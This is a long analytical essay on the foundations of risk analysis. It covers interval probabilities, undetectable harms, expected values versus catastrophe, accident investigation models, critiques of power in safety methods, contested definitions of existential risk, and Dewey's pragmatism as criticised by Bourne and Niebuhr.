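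Sometimes the evidence does not support any single probability. Aven imagines an analyst who knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and that its most likely value is one half. Many distributions fit that description, and an analyst who picks one claims knowledge they do not have. The analyst can instead state an interval, which Aven and colleagues interpret as a refusal to be more precise. Aven and Zio (2010) sort the ways of representing uncertainty into five main categories, and ordinary probabilistic analysis is only one of them. If the analyst says that the sensor's failure probability is between 0.0005 and 0.003, that does not settle whether the sensor meets the company's limit, and somebody still has to decide whether it goes on the press.

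### Harm that no study can detect

Beliefs about knowledge can affect a decision more directly than the sensor example suggests. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, each reaching 1,000 people. The first gives 0.5 per cent of them a liver cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so doctors can identify the five victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent. A study can detect that increase, but nobody can tell which of the fifteen or so patients the chemical made ill. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent. It also causes five extra cases, but nobody can detect the increase, because the number of lung cancers in a group that size varies by more than five through chance alone.

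Such hidden effects can be large. Hansson says that, as a rough rule, studies of human populations reliably detect an increase only if it is at least a tenth of the existing rate. If a disease kills about one person in ten, an exposure could kill one more in a hundred without even a sensitive study detecting it. The limits proposed for tolerable risks of death are usually one in 100,000 or one in a million. Hansson finds a gap of two to four orders of magnitude between what science can detect and what most people would tolerate.

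In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an organisation of radiation specialists, advised against numerical risk estimates below certain doses. It pointed out that nobody could detect any harm at such low doses and described zero health effects as the most likely outcome. Hansson thinks this position is untenable. If someone pours a little hot water into a lake, no thermometer will register the change, but we know from elementary physics that the lake has become warmer.

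A company that accepts only observed effects as knowledge would do nothing about the third chemical. One that also accepts inference from mechanisms might divide the lowest dose at which anyone has seen harm by 1,000, the kind of safety factor Hansson suggests for a gap of three orders of magnitude. The limit on a permit can therefore depend on what the company counts as knowledge, and a practitioner who says "we only go by the data" has taken a position on that question. The stricter company isn't necessarily right, since applying a factor of 1,000 to every suspected substance would also restrict many harmless ones.

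### One death a year or a thousand at once

Suppose a country can store its ammonia in two ways. If it uses many small tanks, handled by 10,000 workers, exactly one worker dies each year. If it uses one large tank beside a town of 1,000 people, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a leak that kills everyone in the town, and otherwise nobody dies. Both options have an expected toll of one death a year, so an analyst who defines risk as expected deaths has no reason to prefer either.

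Over fifty years, the small tanks kill fifty people. The large tank has about a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and about a 5 per cent chance of destroying the town. Hansson accepts that expected values are a good guide when there are many similar events. If seat belts would reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will in fact survive each year. Averaging fails for a rare event because nobody can know in advance which option will kill fewer people. *Contributions to risk management*, a work from the University of Stavanger, similarly finds expected values rational across a large portfolio but warns that they give too little weight to uncertainty and caution. A government responsible for thousands of separate hazards might therefore be indifferent between the tanks, but the town has no such portfolio over which to average its losses.

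A defender of expected values can reply that the analyst has counted the wrong thing. A thousand deaths in one town also destroy its school, its fire service and most of its families, so they may be worse than a thousand deaths in different places. The analyst could raise the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by its probability. The small tanks would still score 1, but the large tank would score about 4. With a power of 2 it would score 1,000. The method can therefore give extra weight to catastrophes, but somebody has to choose the power, which can't be derived from accident statistics.

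The distribution of risks and benefits is harder to account for. If deaths among the workers fall at random, each worker has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a given year, while each person in the town has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The townspeople may also get little of the profit. Hansson describes a polluting plant in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population exceed the total harm to health, although the harm falls on the neighbours. As with the press, the expected toll leaves out who bears the harm and who benefits.

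Fairness to individuals can favour the option with the larger expected toll. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory and only one repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90 per cent chance of being killed. If the gas is released instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if he goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson argues that someone could still rationally refuse to send the man in, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Many people would disagree with that refusal, but they could not show that it rests on a miscalculation.

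Consent may again be a reason to treat the tanks differently. The workers might know the danger and accept it for higher pay, whereas nobody asked the town. Requiring actual consent from everyone exposed would protect the town, but it would also let any resident forbid the neighbours to drive. Requiring only that people would agree under ideal conditions is difficult too, because reasonable people have different attitudes to risk. Theories of rights have a similar difficulty. They forbid me to kill you but provide no principled threshold below which a chance of killing you is permissible. Hansson concludes that none of the main moral theories has a satisfactory way of dealing with risk.

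The philosopher who argues this most carefully reports that the foundations are unfinished, which is awkward for anyone who wants risk managers to begin with them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he makes a more modest proposal. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but it can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits that works to that person's advantage. An official could apply this to the tank without first settling moral philosophy, by asking what the town receives in return and whether its people would be better off without the arrangement.

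Kaplan and Garrick, by contrast, thought that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that one should compare options with all their costs, benefits and risks. Faced with two designs, they would put the risk curves side by side, state the extra cost of the safer one and ask, "Is it worth it to you?" This approach is sensible when the same person will pay the cost and run the risk. With the ammonia tanks, the answer depends on whether the company or the town is asked.

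### Eight manuals

Worked examples show that concepts can change a decision. To find out whether they do so in working organisations, we have to look at what people use there. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight accident investigation manuals. They examined each manual's accident model (its assumptions about how factors combine to cause or prevent accidents), the kinds of factor it covered, and the activities that made up an investigation.

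All eight manuals relied on complex linear models, in which several lines of causes lead to an accident. They generally considered factors concerning people, technology, organisation and information. The study found that the causes investigators identify reflect the model's assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

Suppose an operator has lost a finger in the press. An investigator with a linear model might trace the injury to a missing guard, the missing guard to trapped scrap, and the scrap to a poor design, and recommend a new guard. A second investigator, who thinks accidents result from many ordinary variations, might notice that jams were slightly more frequent that month, the fitters slightly behind and the orders slightly larger, though none of these would count as a failure by itself. The second might recommend some slack in the production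 schedule, which the first would have had no reason to consider.

An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) makes the stronger claim that linear models are no longer adequate for modern process plants. It adds that investigation methods are based on accident models, although people rarely recognise these models. This supports the critics' view that a practitioner can hold a theory of accidents without knowing it.

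But the study of manuals is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Experienced investigators may depart from the manual when a case calls for it. More importantly, all eight manuals used the same general type of model, so the sample could not show that a different type leads to different findings. A direct test would give the same accident file to several groups of investigators, randomly assign each group a different model, and compare the causes they named.

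There is a further step between the causes and the remedy. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) contrast actual investigations with the ideal in which investigators first identify the causes and then fix them. Earlier research had already found cognitive and political biases that lead away from this ideal, and their study concerns the other considerations that decide which remedies investigators recommend. A factory might trace an injury to its production targets and still buy a new guard, because the safety department has a budget for guards and no say over targets. In that case a better accident model would improve the report and leave the press as it was. (Who controls an investigation is a separate matter from which model it uses.)

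### One ammonia plant

Another way to test the claim is to have different analysts assess the same system. In the European ASSURANCE exercise, several teams analysed the same ammonia plant, and their results varied. Differences between plants cannot explain this variation, as they might in the manuals study.

However, many differences between the teams could explain their different results. One team may take the failure rate of a hose from a national database and another from the manufacturer. One may assume a light wind, which lets a cloud of ammonia linger, and another a strong one. They may use different equations for the spread of the gas, or one may overlook a valve. Analysts could differ in all these ways even if they shared a definition of risk and an interpretation of probability. To isolate the effect of foundations, the organisers would have to keep the data and models the same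 and vary only the concepts.

Some choices are hard to classify as foundational or practical. In a 2017 announcement from the Society for Risk Analysis, Robert Goble of Clark University argues that the boundary of an assessment is both kinds of concern, and notes that a nuclear risk assessment without earthquakes "tells a different story" from one that includes them. Including earthquakes surely changes the result, but a competent engineer would include them because they can damage reactors, and would not need a theory of knowledge to do so.

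Dangers that nobody has thought of make a better case for philosophy. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete, so the total risk calculated from it could not be trusted. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" and treating the absence of any such accident so far as evidence about how often one might occur. They could do this because they understood probability as a degree of belief. An analyst who accepts only observed frequencies could only enter zero for that category. Their method still has a gap, because years without an unforeseen accident may limit its likely frequency but provide little evidence of how much damage it would do.

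Foundations also affect how to interpret the disagreement between the ammonia teams. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, define reliability as the extent to which an assessment gives the same results when repeated. If an assessment is meant to measure a true level of risk, widely different results mean that most of the teams measured badly. Aven and his co-authors prefer to see an assessment as a description of what the analysts know and do not know. On that view, the results may differ because the teams had different knowledge, and an official should compare their assumptions before considering whether to average their numbers. She might learn, for example, that the whole dispute comes from different assumptions about one hose, and have it tested.

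### When a convention is enough

Practitioners can answer much of this well by agreeing on a convention. A company can write into its rules that every safety sensor must meet the limit at the 95 per cent upper bound. The three engineers then no longer need to argue about what probability means, and the supplier knows it must run 2,995 clean trials. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with a two-century quarrel partly by giving each side its own word. Aven notes that the nuclear industry has used their definition of risk for more than three decades, which suggests that a settled convention can serve a demanding field for a long time.

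The reply is that a convention still needs a reason. Almost any reason will do for choosing which side of the road a country drives on, as long as everyone drives on the same side. The 95 per cent rule needs a better one, because a different threshold would change how well the operators are protected and how much the company pays. At 99 per cent, the supplier would need 4,603 clean trials. Citing the rule does not answer an operator who asks why the company chose 95, because she is asking how it weighed the risk to her fingers against the cost of testing.

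The reason need not be very deep, though. The company could say that a hidden defect would be much worse than some wasted tests, that its other suppliers already meet 95 per cent, and that nobody has been hurt by a sensor that passed. A frequentist, a Bayesian, a utilitarian and a believer in rights could all accept this, so Sunstein's kind of agreement is possible here too. Any reason the company gives, however, will involve values. Aven and colleagues separate the evidence science requires to accept a claim from the evidence a particular decision requires, and they hold that the second depends partly on the decision-maker's values.

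A convention may also stay in use after the reason for it has gone. The Swedish nuclear industry had used the same method of incident investigation since the 1990s, intended to give equal attention to people, technology and organisation. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, surveyed the alternatives for the Swedish regulator, which wanted to compare them with the established method. Nobody had to reconsider the theory of accidents at every incident, but the regulator needed to know what the method assumed so that the theory could be reconsidered when necessary.

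Hansson defends a similar habit in individuals. Nobody can keep every uncertainty in mind, so people treat many uncertain beliefs as certain for the time being. An engineer designing a new machine questions a few parts at a time and takes the others for granted. Hansson thinks this is rational as long as she can return to her doubts when the stakes change. He imagines checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked whether to pull the trigger, he would say no, and he does not think this would be inconsistent.

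## The claim that safety methods carry an account of power

When a company requires its safety sensors to pass at the 95 per cent bound, somebody has chosen that figure, and it was probably not the operator whose hands go under the die. Some critics think that most safety methods contain choices like this, and that managers who adopt a method usually accept its choices without noticing.

### Robert Long's argument

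Robert Long, the consultant who puts the claim most bluntly, founded Human Dymensions, where he is principal and trainer. He calls his approach the social psychology of risk. His blog posts show what he believes, but they are poor evidence about the safety industry. His argument may be sound, but he gains if readers accept it, because he sells training. Long's *Safety Methods Emerge From Methodology* opens with news of his workshops on philosophy and risk, and managers who fear that their checklists hide a philosophy are likely customers.

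The argument starts from the premise that every method comes from a methodology, a word Long uses almost as a synonym for philosophy. He says that someone who works through a checklist is enacting a philosophy that another person designed. One of his examples is the hierarchy of control, the standard ranking of safety measures, which puts removing a hazard at the top and rules and protective equipment near the bottom. The premise is plausible if it means that a method makes sense only given certain assumptions. The hierarchy, for example, assumes that a steel guard is more dependable than a tired person's attention. The premise is weaker as a claim about how methods originated, because fitters could have learned from experience that guards work better than warning signs before anyone wrote down why.

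Long holds that a methodology includes a view of persons and of power. He asks what theory of power and personhood dominates the hierarchy of control, but does not answer. At least two answers fit. One is that operators are the unreliable part of the factory, so engineers should design around them. Another is that the owner controls the machine, so he must make it safe before he asks anything of the operator. The first gives authority to engineers and the second puts a duty on owners, but both lead to the same ranking of measures, so knowing the method is not enough to tell which theory of power its users hold.

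Long concludes from this that nobody can separate a philosophy from its understanding of power, and that pragmatists are naive to try. This also assumes that people who don't state a view of power can't see power at work, which seems false. A supervisor who has never read political theory may know why no operator sits on the safety committee.

### The ethics chapter

Long's preferred example is *Ethics and Professional Practice* (2019), a chapter from the Australian Institute of Health and Safety (AIHS), the professional body for safety practitioners. The chapter was a joint project with a Canadian certification board and is part of the body of knowledge that the institute offers to universities and employers. In *ASSP the Ethics Amateurs*, Long says the chapter never mentions the word "power".

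The word "power" is also missing from the chapter's abstract and table of contents, so Long may well be right that the chapter doesn't use it. But the chapter does appear to cover the subject. Its contents list sections on managing conflicts, on how governance and leadership affect ethical decisions, and on speaking up. A passage that Long quotes in *Ethical Responsibility in Safety* names obedience to authority and conformity to the group among the reasons people fail to address a conflict of interest. For example, a safety adviser who keeps quiet because her boss wants the press running is under her boss's power.

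Long makes a milder and more defensible version of the complaint in *Silence, Power and an Ethic of Risk*, where he objects that the chapter leaves out the nature of power. Obedience and speaking up both concern an individual facing a superior, and the table of contents has no section on who decides what an adviser may investigate or whose interests a code of ethics serves. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Tell me how if I can comply with the OHS law* (2022) makes a related criticism without any theory of power. It describes the chapter's focus on the ethics of the individual professional as valid but of limited relevance to most of the community, and calls for a broader treatment of what a duty of care requires.

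In *The AIHS BoK and Ethics*, Long also counts words in the BoK's chapter on ethics. He finds "duty" 21 times, "obligation" 30 times, "relationship" 5 times and "humility" not at all, and concludes that the chapter is "all about power for the professional". But the chapter has a section on the legal obligations of safety professionals and an appendix that explains duty-based ethics alongside its rivals. A chapter covering this material would use the word "obligation" often even if it rejected duty-based ethics. Long also calls the chapter's ethic both deontological and utilitarian, although philosophers usually treat these as competing theories.

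### Who decides what is practical

Dekker and Nyce make a more careful case. They use "safety in power" to mean power as a possession, which protects an operator who can stop the press without asking, but also a manager who can decide what the accident report will say. They use "power in safety" to mean power as a process, which operates in forms and procedures before anyone gives an order.

Maurizio Catino, another safety scholar, had suggested in a footnote that pragmatic considerations determine which organisational causes investigators look for and where they stop searching. Dekker and Nyce reply that this avoids the question of who defines what is pragmatic, which is the best question they raise. For example, a plant manager may say it is no use tracing an injury back to a delivery contract because the plant can't change the contract. The manager is right that he can't change it, but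 the sales director who signed it could.

This is a fair criticism of everyday pragmatism, because whether a remedy "works" depends partly on what the person judging it is able to alter. (Dewey's critics made a similar complaint about his faith in discussion.)

Dekker and Nyce's most vivid example is two Boeing 737s that flipped over shortly before landing and crashed. In their account, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal, and compared them to drivers who panic and hit the accelerator instead of the brake. The rudder's power-control units turned out to need a very expensive fix, and this kind of crash never happened again after the fix was made.

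The example shows who stood to gain from a finding of pilot error. It is weaker evidence that power determines what investigators find, because they did not accept the explanation that suited a very large company. Having a motive to offer an explanation also doesn't make it false. The representatives could have been right about the pedals, and only the state of the rudder units could show that they weren't.

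Some of their other cases are harder to interpret. Two years before the Exxon Valdez disaster, another tanker leaked about a million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Alaska, and hardly anyone noticed because the oil never reached the shore. Dekker and Nyce suggest that this apparent luck may be an effect of organisational power. Power might explain why nobody treated the spill as more important, but it wouldn't explain why the oil stayed at sea.

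Dekker and Nyce also disagree with an older explanation of why investigators blame operators so often. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that finding faulty design would mean costly shutdowns and finding bad management would threaten the people in charge, whereas blaming the operator preserves the system. At the end of their article, Dekker and Nyce propose a less sinister explanation. Investigators can demonstrate a causal link more easily the closer they stay to the injury in space and time, so accepted standards of proof lead them to the operator even if nobody is protecting themselves.

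These explanations make different predictions. If Perrow is right, investigators who don't depend on the company should blame operators less. If ease of proof is the reason, independence should make little difference, and a factory would have to change what it accepts as evidence to get different findings. A safety manager who wrongly accepts Perrow's explanation could spend his budget on outside investigators who reach the same conclusions as his own staff.

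### Safety culture and those at the bottom

Much of the research on power and safety began as criticism of the idea of safety culture, the values, beliefs and habits concerning risk that members of an organisation supposedly share. Stian Antonsen complained in a 2009 article that safety researchers rarely addressed power and so made organisations look more harmonious than they are. Ten years later, Antonsen and Almklov reviewed the later research in *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research* (2019). They discuss "boundary processes", in which groups with different expertise, language and conventions about method have to deal with the same unclear problem. For example, if a fitter tells an engineer that a press sounds wrong and the engineer wants a failure rate, whether the press is stopped that afternoon depends on which of them has to put the problem in the other's terms.

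In a 2009 review quoted by Dekker and Nyce, the sociologist Susan Silbey argues that talk of safety culture helps to allocate responsibility. When managers offer culture as both the explanation of an accident and its remedy, she says, they obscure the different interests and power relations inside the organisation, and attention often settles on low-level workers. If a factory blames a worker's lost finger on "poor safety culture", it is more likely to give operators a talk than to review the parts target. Silbey adds that talk of safety culture need not have this effect, so her claim is weaker than Long's.

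Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues (2014) use Foucault to extend the criticism in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*. The term "safety culture" spread after investigators used it to explain the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. A database search found 10 publications that mentioned it before 1991, fewer than 200 in the following decade, and about 2,500 in all. Henriqson and colleagues find the same three statements in guides for hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants: safety is the core value, managers must commit to it, and workers must commit to it too.

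The first of the four effects they describe is an appearance of agreement. If everyone is assumed to value safety, an operator who says the target makes safe work impossible seems to lack commitment, when she is pointing out a conflict between two things the company wants. In one study, researchers looking for a single safety culture found three. They also found that managers stressed machine time in one setting and safety in another.

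The next effect is discipline. Workers who know they may be audited, filmed or supervised begin to monitor themselves. Henriqson and colleagues use the term "biopolitical control" for control of whole organisations, which consultants and regulators compare on a scale, in one version from "pathological" up to "generative". They borrow Foucault's word "governmentality" for the link between these levels. For example, if national statistics list failure to follow procedures as a common cause of accidents, a factory supervisor starts checking whether an operator follows procedures.

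The description is illuminating, but much of the evidence consists of documents that Henriqson and colleagues chose as illustrations. They leave the question of how workers respond to later research. Some of the passages they quote also place responsibility on management. For example, an international aviation manual gives directors and managers the ultimate responsibility for sound safety practices, and a union representative could quote that sentence to an owner who wants to retrain the operators.

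Dekker and Nyce find a similar problem in a procedure that many would consider neutral. Some hospitals use a set of rules to sort staff mistakes into ordinary human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness, each with its own consequences. Managers apply the rules, but the result can look as if the procedure produced it by itself. In research that Dekker and Nyce cite, doctors had the most favourable view of how fairly their hospitals handled mistakes and nurses the least, and many staff believed that discipline depended on who had made the error. These are perceptions, which a hospital could check by comparing what happened to doctors and nurses who made the same mistake.

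### A fingertip on the night shift

An ordinary accident investigation shows where authority enters a safety method. Suppose a press operator loses a fingertip at four in the morning, and the machine's safety guard is on the floor beside it. The factory's manual has four steps: describe the event, trace the causes, write the findings and recommend a remedy.

The title of an incident file affects whom the investigator interviews first and which questions seem relevant. Suppose a shift supervisor opens a file called "Guard removed by operator". "Press able to run without guard" would be equally accurate, but it would lead the investigator to the people who bought a press without an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the guard is off.

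He then works backwards. The finger was under the die because the guard was off, and the guard was off because it trapped scrap. There was more scrap than usual because the purchasing department had switched to cheaper steel. Nobody stopped to clear it properly because the target was 400 parts a shift, which came from a delivery contract. This chain has no natural end. The manual tells him to stop at a cause the company can correct, but he stops at the guard because he reports to the plant manager, who controls guards and training but not steel or contracts.

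The findings could truthfully read "The operator did not refit the guard" or "Operators could not keep the guard on and meet the target". The plant manager and the company's lawyer both read the draft, and either might object to the sentence about the target. The operator signed a statement in hospital but never sees the draft, so her objection to the first sentence never reaches the person writing the report.

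If the problem is that she did not refit the guard, the obvious remedy is to retrain her. The session costs the company perhaps $200, and she gets a note in her file. An interlock would cost the owner $5,000, and a lower target would reduce his weekly output. In this version, the remedy falls mostly on the person with the least influence over the report, even though everyone has followed the manual and nobody has lied.

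The same manual could produce a different result if a joint committee ran the investigation.

| Step | Plant manager in charge | Joint committee with operators |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | "Guard removed by operator" | "Press able to run without guard" |
| Where the search stops | The guard | The target for parts per shift |
| Who reads the draft | Plant manager and lawyer | The committee and the injured operator |
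| Who bears the remedy | Operator, through retraining | Owner, through an interlock and lower output |

The committee's column describes only a possible response. Operators can be hard on a colleague who took a short cut, especially if they lose a bonus because of her. Some plant managers would order the interlock right away.

### Whose catastrophe

A parallel dispute concerns existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant way of defining it rests on contested values and suits elites. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". The second part of this definition depends on what counts as desirable. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes a failure to reach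 technological maturity, so a billion years in which people lived fairly and sustainably but made no major technological progress would count as one.

Cremer and Kemp trace this result to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond human biology, total utilitarians want the greatest total well-being across all lives, and strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people alive today. Few people seem to accept all three. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, a much broader group than total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

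The charge about elites concerns who does the research and who pays for it. The field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it gets a disproportionate share of its money from millionaires and billionaires. Its ideas closely resemble an outlook popular in Silicon Valley. Cremer and Kemp think this affects its advice. For example, in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord rated artificial intelligence the largest contributor to existential risk over the next century, but he recommended research into making very capable systems safe rather than delaying them, stopping them or putting them under democratic control.

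One defence is that these scholars explore ideas while governments make the decisions, but Cremer and Kemp reply that the scholars seek influence and have obtained some, including a mention of existential risk in a report by the UN Secretary-General. Ord's approach suggests a better defence. He speaks of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential without defining that potential, and wants people to work it out together in a "Long Reflection" once the worst dangers have passed. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to an undefined potential. They concede, though, that hardly anyone wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove many futures that different people consider good. Ord's defence therefore works well for extinction but poorly for technological stagnation.

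Defenders can also make their case without counting future generations. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive amounts to eight million expected deaths, and taking that seriously requires no unusual moral theory. Cremer and Kemp accept that a belief isn't false just because it is unpopular, but they object to relying on a single unrepresentative view when the moral questions are so uncertain.

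The link to elite interests is the weakest part of the case. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition could demand that AI companies wait a hundred years, since a century is a tiny part of a future that might last a billion years. Ord's recommendation also requires a view about whether anyone can stop the technology or ought to build it. Cremer and Kemp suggest that his advice is based on such a view, which could suit the companies under any definition of risk.

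Their remedy is more moderate than their criticism might suggest. They would separate the study of how likely a catastrophe is from the debate over which kinds of society are worth protecting, and involve far more people in that debate. They admit that risk analysis will always contain some value judgments. But their proposal makes sense only if researchers can at least partly separate how they estimate danger from the question of who decides what to protect.

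### Inseparable, or only a default

These papers support two theses. The strong thesis is that method and power are inseparable, so changing one always changes the other. The weak thesis is that a method's defaults, such as who signs a form and where an investigation stops, allocate authority unless somebody overrides them.

Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen come close to the strong thesis in *When safety science meets the practitioners*, where they say they consider knowledge and power inseparable. They studied the arrival of general safety management systems in Norwegian railways and shipping, using documents, interviews with around 80 seafarers and about 300 hours of observation on cargo ships. In both industries, they saw experienced workers and their knowledge of particular trains or ships lose influence to people who knew the standards.

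They explain this partly through "model monopoly", the Norwegian scholar Stein Bråten's term for a discussion in which only one side has the concepts that count as relevant. A deckhand with thirty years' experience of one ship may have nothing to enter on a general risk form. Teaching him the form can make matters worse, because he then has to argue in terms that someone else developed for other purposes. Long's own position carries a similar danger. He says that people need practice in philosophy, deconstruction and critical discourse analysis to perceive the philosophy beneath a method, which would leave most operators depending on someone with his kind of training.

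The Norwegian study is good evidence for the weak thesis, but it assumed inseparability from the start and did not test it. Bråten suggests breaking a model monopoly by bringing in rival experts, widening the subject of discussion, or helping the weaker side develop its knowledge on its own terms. These suggestions count somewhat against inseparability, because if a shipping company could follow them and keep its management system, it would change who has influence without changing the method.

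Dekker and Nyce describe two more cases that complicate the strong thesis, though they don't present them that way. Nurses sometimes threaten to use a hospital's incident reporting system against a doctor who won't do what they think a patient needs, so a system that lets managers monitor nurses can also give nurses leverage over doctors. In the other case, junior surgeons have learned to speak up but still need letters of recommendation from the seniors they question, so the new way of communicating has left the hierarchy unchanged.

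Dekker and Nyce could answer that power was present throughout, so the method was never separate from it. That is true, but it reduces the strong thesis to the claim that people always use methods within relations of power. This is also true of other activities, such as family dinners, and it gives a factory no reason to prefer one checklist to another.

A defender might instead say that who uses a method is part of the method. The plant manager and the joint committee would then be using different methods, even with identical manuals on the table. Long's practical advice runs into this difficulty. Long, in *Types of Power and the Power of Types in Safety*, lists ten types of power, from reward and punishment to charisma and tantrums, and tells safety people to relinquish their power before they start a conversation. If a supervisor can give up control and still carry out the same safety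 observation, method and power are separable. If giving up control automatically turns it into a different method, the strong thesis is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. (An operator may also doubt that a supervisor has relinquished anything while he still draws up her shifts.)

To test the strong thesis, researchers would have to vary the investigation method and who has authority over the investigation independently. They could take forty factories and assign each of two investigation manuals at random to ten where the plant manager runs investigations and ten where a joint committee does. They would record where each search stopped and who bore the cost of the remedy. If the results depended on who ran the investigation and hardly at all on the manual, that would count heavily against the strong thesis. The comparison of eight manuals by Lundberg and colleagues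 cannot settle this, because it did not vary who ran the investigations.

The weak thesis could also turn out to be false. A company could test it by changing one default in half its factories, so that the injured worker writes the first account of the event and has to sign the final report. If those factories retrained operators as often as the others and bought no more interlocks, the change would have made no difference to the remedies. The company would need injury data to find out whether fewer workers lost fingers. A manager who finds the weak thesis plausible could start this trial next month without a theory of personhood.

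## Whether pragmatism expects discussion to settle conflicts of interest

A manager may want injured workers to write the first account of an accident, but the owner may forbid it. The manager can explain his reasons again, but the owner may have understood them the first time. Some critics who call pragmatism naive have cases like this in mind. They say pragmatists treat every dispute as a problem people haven't yet understood, and so prescribe more facts and more talk to parties who understand each other well but want different things.

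### A guard that does not pay its buyer

Suppose a firm could fit guards to a row of presses for $100,000 over the life of the machines and prevent $160,000 of harm. Without the guards, the firm would bear $40,000 of that harm, mostly in lost production, and the workers would bear $120,000 in lost pay, pain and disability. The guards would make the two sides together $60,000 better off but the firm alone $60,000 worse off, so the firm doesn't install them.

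A safety adviser who thinks the owner has underestimated the danger may commission a better study. If it finds twice as much harm, divided in the same proportions, the firm's share rises to $80,000, which is still less than the guards cost. Because the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, the guards would save it money only if they prevented more than $400,000 of harm in total. Below that figure, the owner can accept every number in the study and still refuse to pay for the guards.

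Sometimes an owner refuses because he has misunderstood the costs. If the study shows that he forgot the cost of training replacements, and that his own share is $110,000, he will probably buy the guards without any pressure. The adviser can try to distinguish a misunderstanding from a conflict of interest by asking whether he would still refuse if he believed her figures. If he would, another study is unlikely to change his mind.

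Discussion might still produce an agreement. The workers could offer to give up $80,000 in wages in return for the guards, and this would leave the firm $20,000 better off and the workers $40,000 better off. But the workers would then be paying most of the cost of protecting their own fingers, and only because the firm was free to leave the presses unguarded. If the law had already required guards, the firm could not have asked for a contribution in exchange for them.

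### Bourne and the war

The essayist Randolph Bourne admired Dewey's philosophy until Dewey supported American entry into the First World War in 1917. Dewey had set out his view of force a year earlier in two essays, "Force and Coercion" and "Force, Violence, and Law". He thought that doing anything takes energy, which becomes violence when it defeats a purpose instead of carrying it out. Dynamite is useful energy when it breaks rock but violence when it kills people. Coercion lies between the two. Making a driver keep to his side of the road frustrates him for a moment, but it allows everyone to travel. In Dewey's view, whether force is justified therefore depends on how effectively and efficiently it serves its end compared with the other available means.

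*Dewey, Pragmatism, and War*, a summary of a 1981 article by the historian John Patrick Diggins, describes how Dewey used the distinction between force and violence to defend entering the First World War. He believed the United States could not stay out and advised troubled liberals to connect their consciences with the forces at work. In *Conscience and Compulsion*, Dewey (1917) wrote of the "serious moral strain" that many young people had felt since the declaration of war. He criticised objectors with strong moral feelings but no specific purpose, and said that conscience was futile unless it attached itself to forces moving in another direction.

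Bourne (1917), in *Conscience and Intelligence in War*, asked where anyone could find such forces. Dewey's method requires that a person dissatisfied with one means or end be able to choose another. In wartime, Bourne argued, victory is the only end, and even a democratic government crushes any opposition that begins to be effective. Within ten weeks, the official position had changed from "peace without victory" to "conquer or submit". He found it curious that people who could neither prevent the war nor devise an alternative still expected to control it. Some who had hoped the war would bring social reform were already complaining that labour had gone unrewarded, that war fortunes were escaping their share of the cost, and that education was getting poorer.

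Bourne also noticed that a person's wishes affect whether he can see coercion. People who agreed with the announced purpose of the war felt they were choosing freely, while dissenters felt the pressure. A supervisor who shares the owner's production target may likewise think that a safety meeting is open to any suggestion, because he, unlike an operator who proposes a lower target, does not test whether it is.

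Bourne himself limited how far this argument counts against pragmatism in general. He said that alternatives disappear in war but not in other social situations. Operators who lose an argument about a guard can usually raise it again next month. A factory can come closer to Bourne's case if the firm signs a rush order with a heavy penalty for each late day. An adviser who agrees to take the guards off for the rush, hoping to improve conditions from the inside, may find that nobody will discuss guards until the order has shipped. Before she agrees, she should find out whether she can change course later.

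Much of Bourne's criticism could come from a pragmatist. If force can be justified only by its results, and war removes the means of correcting a mistake, then a believer in experiment has an unusually good reason to avoid war. Bourne drew this conclusion and described Dewey as applying his philosophy in its least convincing form. His broader complaint was that Dewey's young followers had learned to organise things efficiently without forming a clear idea of the society they wanted. This describes everyday pragmatism very well. It applies less well to Dewey's theory, which treats goals as open to revision, although this does not ensure that people will question those goals when their country is at war.

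By 1939 Dewey had reversed his position and argued that American democracy would collapse under the strain of another international war. Diggins concludes that pragmatism cannot supply reliable knowledge before people act, when they need it most. A fallibilist could answer that Dewey had learned from experience. But American democracy survived the next war, so he seems to have misjudged the effects of war twice, in opposite directions. A version of Bourne's criticism still holds: judging force by its consequences is poor protection when nobody can foresee those consequences or stop the fighting once it has started.

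### Niebuhr on privilege

Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian, had confronted the car makers while he was a pastor in Detroit. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he argued that dominant groups give up their privileges only when another power forces them to. Meinhart (2002), in *A More Luminous Life*, describes Niebuhr and Dewey as friends and fellow pragmatists, and says that Dewey campaigned for Niebuhr when he ran for office. But Niebuhr also called Dewey "a typical and convenient example" of errors he had found among reformers generally.

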